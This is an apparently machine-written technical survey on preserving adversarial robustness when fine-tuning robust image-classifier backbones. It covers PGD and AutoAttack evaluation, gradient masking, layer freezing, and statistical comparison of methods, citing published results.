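# Keeping adversarial robustness when fine-tuning a robust vision backbone

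## What a robust backbone is and how fine-tuning damages it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer after someone makes a small change to the input intended to cause an error. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case versions of its training images, provides a useful amount but takes a great deal of computation and data. It is therefore attractive to do it once, on a large collection such as ImageNet, and reuse the network for other image tasks. But fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a network to new images, can remove nearly all of the robustness while ordinary accuracy rises, so someone who tracks only ordinary accuracy will not notice the loss.

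### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that deep networks get some inputs wrong that a person cannot tell from regular ones. These inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation based on a dot product. A linear unit gives an input x the score w·x. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the score rises most when every value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. With n pixel values and an average weight of magnitude m, the change is εmn. This grows with n even if ε stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because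 its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but their parts behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Here it is usually an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. On the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8/255 (written ε = 8 in many papers) allows each value to change by up to 8. Some robust models are instead trained under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so ε = 3 for those models does not mean 3/255.

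A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports an ordinarily trained network with 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

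### PGD and adversarial training

The attack behind that zero is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the same machinery as training, but the weights θ stay fixed and the image moves, in the direction that raises the loss L:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its true label and 𝒮 is the set of changes that the budget allows. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. PGD-k means k such steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget.

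Measured robust accuracy depends on the number of steps in the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports robust accuracies for the same CIFAR-10 network of 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A robust accuracy is an upper estimate that a better attack can lower, so many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

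Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimization with a maximization inside it. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, each with its own perturbation δᵢ, it reads:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is ordinary training. Each training step runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images in the batch with the perturbed versions, and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case image. The method works even though the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for modern networks and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Training with PGD-7 at ε = 8 gave the CIFAR-10 network just mentioned, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2%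 clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training had already lowered it by about eight points before any transfer.

### Backbone, head, and the case for reuse

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) writes a classifier as f(x) = W g(x). The function g is the backbone, the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The matrix W is the head, a final linear layer that turns features into class scores. A new task has new classes, so it always needs a new head. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new head, while full fine-tuning updates both. Here, a robust backbone is a g taken from a network trained adversarially on a large source dataset.

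Adversarial training directly on the new task is slow because every weight update first requires an attack. Shafahi and colleagues report that this often increases training time by an order of magnitude or more. It also works poorly on small datasets. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simple problem, two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, in a regime where one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching the same robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, whatever the learning algorithm. The paper also reports a similar gap in practice. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on the test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and many downstream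 datasets have a small fraction of that.

A robust backbone can also improve clean accuracy. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models on twelve downstream datasets and found that the robust ones matched or beat the others, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. On CIFAR-10, the robust model reached 95.50% with linear probing, against 81.29% for the ordinary one; with full fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 98.70% against 97.72%. They released their models, which makes them a natural starting point. But the comparison was of clean accuracy, and they chose the perturbation budget for training that gave the best results on that measure. This was an ℓ2 budget of 3 for CIFAR-10 and about a tenth of that for most of the other datasets. Someone who wants robustness on the new task may need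 a different model from the same collection. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) notes that fine-tuning a robust model takes the same amount of computation as fine-tuning an ordinary one; the extra computation goes into training the source model.

An ordinary backbone is a poor substitute for a robust one. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) traced the fragility of fine-tuned models to non-robust features inherited from the pretrained network. Adversarial training on the new task does not reliably fix this. In the experiments of *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), it often performed much worse than standard fine-tuning, and sometimes close to random guessing.

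Whether robustness survives the move to a new task is less settled. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, still describes it as an open question, but proves that robustness does survive for one idealized family of models and tasks. Those models adapt by reading clean examples in their input, with all weights fixed. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights, which damages robustness.

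### What clean fine-tuning does to the features

Clean fine-tuning means training on the new task with unmodified images only. Its objective is the adversarial training objective without the inner maximization, which leaves the average loss on the unmodified images. Two models with the same predictions on those images get the same loss, even if one of them fails at the slightest perturbation. Because the objective has no term that rewards stability under perturbation, it does not steer gradient updates toward preserving that stability.

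This does harm mainly when the most predictive features are not the stable ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this is often the case. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each x. The clean loss depends only on usefulness, so a faint texture that happens to go with one class counts as much as the outline of an ear if both predict the label equally well.

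"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" presents evidence that networks can learn from fragile features, which help predict the class but can be changed by tiny perturbations. One experiment perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled the image with that class. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images still reached good accuracy on the normal test set. It can only have learned this from the perturbations. In a second experiment, the training images retained only what a robust network's features respond to, and ordinary training on them produced a classifier with considerable robust accuracy. Whether clean training damages robustness therefore depends on which features the trainable weights can reach. Freezing a robust backbone keeps most of the fragile features out of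 reach, while full fine-tuning makes them available again.

This account doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit flaws specific to one set of weights rather than any predictive feature. Fine-tuning could plausibly create some of these flaws too.

Fine-tuning can remove almost all of a backbone's robustness. Shafahi and colleagues transferred an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 using only clean images. With the backbone frozen, the network reached 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy (PGD-20, ε = 8). When they trained the whole network with a negligible penalty on changes to its features, clean accuracy rose to 89.07% and robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. The second model looks 17 points better if only clean accuracy is measured, but it is about as vulnerable to attack as a model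 that never had adversarial training.

Besides the frozen layers, the two runs also differ in data augmentation, which only the frozen run used. But the fine-tuned run trained only the head for its first half and never updated the batch-normalization parameters. People take both precautions to protect a backbone, yet the run's robustness still collapsed.

Nern and colleagues supply a measurement closer to the cause. They prove that on any dataset

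$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss}\;\le\; C\, L(W)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\left\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\right\|_2$$

where C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss (a bound on how much a function can enlarge a difference between two inputs) and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. The last factor is the average distance by which the worst perturbation moves the features. On CIFAR-10, with another robust CIFAR-100 network as the backbone, this distance was 0.98 after linear probing and 8.93 after full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy went from 42.2% to 3.9%, while clean accuracy went from 70.9% to 94.2%.

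With a robust ImageNet backbone, the same comparison gave different results. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning on clean images kept more robust accuracy than linear probing, 38.4% against 15.8%. The figures were 63.5% and 0% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and about 85% for both methods on the landscape photographs of Intel Image. Nern and colleagues point to the mismatch between ImageNet photographs and tiny images enlarged to the same size. The backbone's features were already unstable on such inputs (the distance was 15.7 on CIFAR-10, against 1.27 on ImageNet), so freezing it preserved very little robustness. Clean fine-tuning can therefore destroy robustness but does not always do so, and how much robustness freezing preserves depends on how stable the backbone's features already are on the new images.

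Robustness can fall even when the task stays the same. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The network lost robustness much faster than clean accuracy. The same pattern appeared when the fine-tuning was adversarial, so pruning caused part of the loss.

### Inherited and added robustness

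Adversarial fine-tuning, which some papers call robust fine-tuning, generates adversarial examples of the new task's images at every step and trains on those. A model's robustness on the new task may come from the backbone or from this training. Inherited robustness is the downstream robust accuracy that remains after clean fine-tuning, and added robustness is the further gain from adversarial fine-tuning. A single robust accuracy does not separate the two, so measuring each requires a clean fine-tuning run from the same backbone for comparison. Inherited robustness requires no extra data or computation downstream but depends on how stable the backbone is on the new images, whereas added robustness depends on the downstream data and the computing budget.

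Some fine-tuning methods use only clean images and try to preserve as much of the backbone's robustness as possible. They include basic linear probing, partial freezing, the learning without forgetting (LwF) penalty, which keeps features close to those of the original backbone, limits on the Lipschitz constant of the retrained layers, and schedules that train the head first. Adversarial linear probing and adversarial fine-tuning need adversarial examples. Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which train a small number of weights beside a frozen backbone, can use either kind of image, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used. The clean-image approach has also been applied to speech. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) first makes speech backbones robust, then widens the classifier's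 margin on each new task without adversarial examples. This raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

Someone fine-tuning a robust backbone on a downstream dataset has six choices to make. They are listed below with the test first, because every later choice depends on it, and adversarial examples last, because training with them takes much more compute.

1. The test: which attack, which budget and which images will decide whether the robustness has survived.
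2. The weights that may change: the head alone, the last few layers, small added modules, or the whole network.
3. Normalization: whether batch-normalization layers keep the means and variances stored from the source data or take new ones from the downstream images. These can shift even when every trainable weight is frozen.
4. The penalty: whether to hold the features or the retrained layers in check, and how strongly.
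5. The schedule: whether the head trains first or together with the backbone, and at what learning rates.
6. Adversarial examples: whether the inherited robustness is enough for the purpose, and if not, which part of the training should use them.

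## Measuring how much robustness survived

Robust accuracy directly measures how much robustness a backbone keeps after fine-tuning, but it is easy to measure wrongly. A weak attack makes it too high, a different perturbation budget can change which method looks best, and on a small test set two models can differ by a few points by chance. Papers on fine-tuning often report gains of one to three points, which is no bigger than some of these errors. Fixing the whole evaluation before training the first model helps prevent researchers from choosing settings that favour a particular result.

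### What to settle before training

A threat model describes what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The usual one combines an ℓ∞ budget, ε, with full access to the model, including its weights. Robust accuracy should be measured at both the budget the application calls for and the one used to train the backbone, or preferably plotted as a curve against ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that testing at a single budget limits the conclusions, because an attack may do well at one value of ε and poorly at another.

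PGD with 10 or 20 steps is fast enough to run during training, but the final figures should come from AutoAttack, run on the same test images for every model. Learning rates, penalty strengths and the stopping epoch should be chosen on separate validation images. The stopping rule can matter as much as the choice of method, because robust accuracy can fall while training continues. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning lost 2.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100 between its best epoch and its last.

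Three baselines, trained from the same backbone on the same downstream data, help in judging the other results. Linear probing on clean images measures how robust the model is when the backbone's features are left unchanged. Full fine-tuning on clean images shows how much robustness is lost without any protection, and adversarial fine-tuning shows how much can be gained with extra computation. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports all three for a robust ImageNet Swin transformer on Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs in 257 classes, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at 8/255.

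| Baseline | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 85.01% | 47.10% | 90.33% | 21.91% |
| Clean full fine-tuning | 87.89% | 0.16% | 98.66% | 0.92% |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 77.35% | 49.13% | 93.02% | 59.12% |

On Caltech-256, linear probing comes within about two points of adversarial full fine-tuning in robust accuracy and has much better clean accuracy, so a more elaborate method has little to add. On CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy is 37 points. A new method with 30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would compare well with the first two baselines but fall far short of the third.

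Baselines should be evaluated as carefully as the new method. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the evaluation of a defence called Sabre put an adversarially trained baseline at 30% robust accuracy, when the correct figure was above 90%.

### Attacking the whole model

The attack should change the image before any preprocessing, because that is the image an attacker would control. Hua and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both build resizing and normalization into the model for this reason. Normalization subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225 on a 0–1 scale. If an attack applies a limit of 8/255 to the normalized values, the original pixels can change by only about 1.8/255, and the model looks far more robust than it is.

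Attacking images after enlarging them, by contrast, underestimates robust accuracy against an attacker who has to submit a small image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels gives it 150,528. An attack on the enlarged image can therefore change 49 times as many values and create patterns that no enlarged CIFAR image could contain.

The gradients must also pass through everything that fine-tuning added: the new head and any adapters or LoRA matrices. An attack computed on the original backbone alone targets a different function from the fine-tuned model, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Hua and colleagues also attack the backbone and its added modules together during training, although they update only the modules and the head.

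Batch normalization should be in test mode, so that it uses its stored means and variances. In training mode it computes them from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Each attack step would also update the stored values, changing the model during the evaluation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units in training, should also be off.

### What PGD misses

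An adversarial example found by PGD proves that the model fails on that image, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have gone wrong. One common cause of attack failure is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients give no usable direction toward them.

Shafahi and colleagues ran into this when they put deeper heads on an ImageNet backbone that had no adversarial training. With the usual linear head, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD-20 was 0.00%. They then added hidden layers of 2,048 units each and trained on clean images. Robust accuracy rose to 0.03% with one hidden layer, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. Nothing in the training rewarded stability, so the increase was suspicious. They repeated the attack on the model with a different loss, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, and robust accuracy went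 back to 0.00%. (Deeper heads on a robust backbone kept their robustness under the same attack.)

Their explanation is a saturated softmax. The softmax turns the head's class scores zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y for the true class y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient with respect to the image as

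$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so both terms are close to 0. PGD can still work with a small gradient because each step uses only the gradient's sign, but limited numerical precision can round the gradient to zero. For example, if there are two classes and the true class's score is 2 higher, its probability is 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it raises the difference to 200 and lowers the other class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD leaves the pixels unchanged.

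Deeper heads make large gaps between class scores more likely. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one hidden layer in the head to fit every CIFAR-100 training image. Once a model classifies all of its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores further apart.

The CW loss leaves out the softmax and compares the scores directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

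The CW margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the true one. Its gradient has no probability factors to shrink it, which is why it revealed the deeper heads' vulnerability. PGD can use this loss in place of cross-entropy with no other change, and papers usually label the result CW-20 or similar. Running PGD with both losses during development takes little compute, and a large gap between the results suggests that gradient masking has inflated the robust accuracy measured by the weaker attack.

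### What AutoAttack adds

The CW loss still scales with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which they call the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. Across 43 models, robust accuracy measured with the CW loss was up to 21 points higher than with DLR and never more than 5 points lower, so DLR was the safer choice.

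A poor step size can also make PGD fail. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD and two attacks of other kinds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps, which removes the need to guess a step size.
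- Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image toward each of nine wrong classes in turn and copes with a saturated softmax.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error and can succeed on some models with masked gradients.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random for up to 5,000 tries and uses no gradients, so masking does not affect it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Running them takes much more compute than PGD-10, with up to 1,900 gradient-based steps per image before Square Attack begins, although an image that one attack has broken can skip the rest. Downstream datasets with few classes also need an adjustment. The targeted DLR formula uses the four highest scores, so it needs at least four classes, and a dataset with fewer than ten classes has fewer than nine wrong classes to target.

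Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the targeted DLR version. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB and at least 32% under both versions of Auto-PGD, but Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack set reduced it to 18.50%. When random search beats gradient-based attacks by this much, it is a strong sign of gradient masking. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient-based attacks were stronger, as expected, leaving about 44–45% robust accuracy compared with 53% under Square Attack.

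Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It works well for an ordinary fine-tuned network, but a method that adds randomness or a step without useful gradients also needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a checklist of such precautions and says that following all of it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Some checks take minutes, such as confirming that more PGD steps don't make a model look more robust. Sabre's published results failed this check, with higher robust accuracy after 100 PGD steps than after a single gradient step.

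Recent guidance emphasizes the attack code more. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, giving each the same number of passes through the model. They scored each implementation from 0 to 100% by how closely it matched the best combined result from all the attacks across the full range of perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. It makes sense to run the attack first on a public robust model with a known AutoAttack score, because code that cannot reproduce that score is unlikely to give reliable results on a fine-tuned model.

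AutoAttack is still in regular use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it at several budgets on 1,024 validation images.

### How the budget can reverse a ranking

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned their robust Swin backbone on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. They trained every model in the table below on PGD-7 examples at 8/255, starting with a randomly initialized head. Bias tuning updates only the backbone's bias terms and the head.

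| Adversarial fine-tuning method | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.55% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 45.45% |
| LoRA | 84.63% | 63.3% | 32.4% | 39.24% |
| Bias tuning | 87.41% | 67.3% | 35.9% | 42.75% |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.85% | 42.5% | 20.1% | 24.79% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, linear probing clearly performs best, 31 points ahead of full fine-tuning. At 8/255, it falls behind both LoRA and bias tuning. Testing at only one of these budgets would therefore give a misleading picture of how well freezing the backbone works.

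The choice of attack also matters here. Linear probing still ranks first under PGD-10 at 8/255, but replacing PGD-10 with AutoAttack lowers its score by 14.6 points and bias tuning's by only 6.9. PGD-10 is therefore not a safe way to rank methods, because it overstates the robustness of some more than others.

Hua and colleagues conjecture that the reversal comes from the backbone's training budget of 4/255. Linear probing cannot change the features, so it can add little robustness beyond that budget, whereas LoRA and bias tuning can adjust the features to the 8/255 examples. This is plausible, but the comparison used a single backbone and cannot rule out other causes. Liu and colleagues varied the backbone's budget, though only for methods that retrain the whole network. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reached 24.8%, 25.8%, 23.5% and 27.7% from backbones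 trained at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, respectively. The largest budget gave the best result, but the dip at 4/255 shows that the relationship is noisy. Until someone repeats the Stanford Dogs comparison with several backbones, it is prudent to expect a frozen backbone to do worse against perturbations larger than its training budget, and to test it on them.

### Comparing methods at the same clean accuracy

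A model must classify an image correctly before an attack can make it fail, so robust accuracy has two factors:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{share of correct images that survive the attack}$$

Higher clean accuracy raises robust accuracy even if the share of correct predictions that survive an attack stays the same. In the Stanford Dogs results at 4/255, the attack left 80% of linear probing's correct predictions intact, compared with 65% for full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning had kept its 65% but matched linear probing's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy would have been about 59%. Roughly 17 points of the 31-point gap in robust accuracy therefore come from full fine-tuning's lower clean accuracy, and the other 14 from its weaker resistance to the attack.

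Shafahi and colleagues noticed the same effect with the LwF penalty. With a strong penalty, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.62%, slightly above the frozen backbone's 17.70%. They cautioned that part of the gain came from better clean accuracy.

The surviving share (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) is not enough to compare models, since a model that classifies only the easiest images correctly may have a high share and still be useless. A weaker LwF penalty in the same experiments gave 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy, while the frozen backbone had 72.05% and 17.70%. The penalized model's surviving share is lower (22% against 25%), but most people would prefer it because its clean accuracy is seven points higher and its robust accuracy is nearly the same.

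A fairer comparison uses each method's trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. Most methods have a setting that trades one for the other, such as the penalty strength, the number of frozen layers or the learning rate. Training at several values of that setting and plotting the two accuracies gives a set of points, and those that no other point beats on both measures form the method's Pareto frontier. One can then compare the methods' robust accuracy at the clean accuracy the application needs. If two frontiers cross, neither method is better at every clean accuracy.

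Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, built such frontiers for seven methods by testing each model repeatedly during training, at first every 50 steps. On Caltech-256, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their robust accuracy peaked near 25% at about step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end, so a table of final results would have missed the peak. The same way of comparing methods applies to robust backbones, but the rankings do not carry over, because these models started from an ordinary backbone and the attack was PGD-15 at only 1/255.

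They also summarized each frontier by the area under it. This makes the frontiers easy to rank, but the area includes parts of the curve that nobody would choose to use. Cinà and colleagues describe a different weakness in the area under a curve of robust accuracy against ε, which is that it depends on clean accuracy, where the curve starts. Neither area can replace a comparison at matched clean accuracy.

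### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample, so a robust accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 test images and 0.5 with 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it is roughly 47–53% for the smaller set and 49–51% for the larger one. If two models were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be larger, about 2.2 points, and a gain of three points would not be convincing.

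Testing both models on the same images usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because many images are easy or hard for both. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are d such images out of n and the two models are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is roughly √d/n. With 1,000 images and 100 disagreements, it is 1.0 percentage point. Counting the disagreements requires each model's result on every image, so these are worth saving as well as the totals.

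If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the 1.5-point difference between LoRA and linear probing on Stanford Dogs at 8/255 could easily be due to chance. Even on the full test set of 8,580 images, the difference would be only about two standard errors. Bias tuning's five-point lead is much less likely to be due to chance.

A larger test set does not reduce variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues repeated some of their experiments three times, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy ranged from about 0.4 to 1.3 points. Papers often report gains of this size. TWINS, which changes how adversarial fine-tuning uses batch normalization, improved robust accuracy by an average of 1.21 points over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 0.69 over a variant called TRADES. Hua and colleagues report larger average gains, 2.44 points under PGD-10 and 3.53 under AutoAttack,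 from a better starting point for the head. An average over several datasets varies less than a single result, but it can hide losses on some of them.

The main TWINS results come from the better of two runs for each method. Averaged over three runs, the gain over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning shrinks from 1.21 points to about 0.5. TWINS is ahead by 2.1 points on Stanford Dogs and behind by 1.4 on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and both differences are about four times their standard error from run-to-run variation. The 1.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 is less than twice its standard error. Reporting the mean and spread of three runs per method on each dataset is enough to reveal differences like these, which a single average or best run hides.

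## Freezing layers: how many to retrain

The simplest way to protect a backbone's robustness is to freeze its early layers and train only the rest on clean images. Training only the head leaves the backbone's features unchanged, but clean accuracy is often low. Also retraining the last few blocks can raise both clean and robust accuracy on the new dataset. Past some point, retraining more blocks continues to raise clean accuracy, but robust accuracy collapses.

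### Why a frozen backbone protects a linear head

The head gives class j the score w_j·g(x), where w_j is that class's row of the matrix W. The lead of the predicted class y over class j is the margin (w_y − w_j)·g(x), and an attacker can change it only by moving the features g(x). If no perturbation within the budget moves them by more than a distance s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left|\text{change in margin}\right|\;\le\; s\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2$$

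For example, suppose a backbone with two features gives g(x) = (2, 1) for an image. If w_y = (2, 0) and w_j = (0, 1), the scores are 4 and 1, so the margin is 3. The difference between the two rows, (2, −1), has length 2.24. If an attack can move the features by at most s = 1, it can lower the margin by at most 2.24, to 0.76, so the prediction cannot change. If s = 1.5, the limit is 3.35, which is more than the margin, so the prediction might change. Training the head on clean images can change the weights and the margin, but it doesn't change s, which depends only on the frozen backbone.

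Nern and colleagues state this as a theorem. The prediction y stays the same under every perturbation smaller than ε if

$$s(x)\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2\;\le\;(w_y-w_j)\cdot g(x)\qquad\text{for every class } j\neq y$$

where s(x) is the greatest distance by which any such perturbation can move the features of x. The theorem assumes that the final layer is linear. It assumes nothing about how anyone trained the backbone or the head, and it holds for any norm on the perturbation. It guarantees a stable prediction, which may still be a wrong one.

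The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the perturbation that moves the features furthest may not move them toward another class. With a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and a linear head for CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of test images met the condition at ε = 8/255, although 42.2% withstood the attack, including every image that met the condition. But Nern and colleagues estimated s(x) with PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation, so meeting the condition in practice does not prove robustness.

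The average of s(x) over a dataset is more useful in practice. It requires neither labels nor a head, so it can be computed before any training. With the robust ImageNet backbone, the average was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. This is in line with the robust accuracy from linear probing, which was about 85% on Intel Image and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are for a budget of only 1/255, so the frozen backbone failed on the enlarged Fashion-MNIST images even under a very weak attack. Backbones differ in the scale of their features, so the distance on new images is informative only when compared with the same backbone's distance on its source images.

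Smaller weights in the head can also narrow the gap between adversarial and clean loss, but this does not necessarily raise robust accuracy. When Nern and colleagues added an L2 penalty on the head for CIFAR-10, the largest row of W shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the gap fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Halving every weight in W, however, would halve both the margins and the distances between rows, so the condition would hold for exactly the same images and no prediction would change.

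### How much robustness a frozen backbone passes on

Shafahi and colleagues measured this for several pairs of datasets by training new linear heads on clean images, using both robust and ordinary backbones. The ordinary backbones never gave more than 0.05% robust accuracy.

| Source and target | ε | Ordinary backbone, clean | Robust backbone, clean | Robust backbone, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
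| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 to the same half | 8/255 | 80.20% | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 to the other half | 8/255 | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Splitting CIFAR-100 into two random sets of 50 classes comes closest to isolating the effect of new classes, because both sets come from the same image collection. Clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower and robust accuracy 9.3 points lower on the new classes than on the classes the backbone was trained on.

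Shafahi and colleagues also average the results for the two halves, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They say this matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100, which gives 59.87% and 22.76%. The comparison favours the frozen backbone, because each of its heads classifies images into 50 classes instead of 100.

The ImageNet backbone came within two to four points of an ordinary backbone's clean accuracy, while the CIFAR backbones fell 8 to 15 points short. But its robust accuracy after transfer was only about half that of adversarial training from scratch on the target data, which reached 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture and the same enlarged images.

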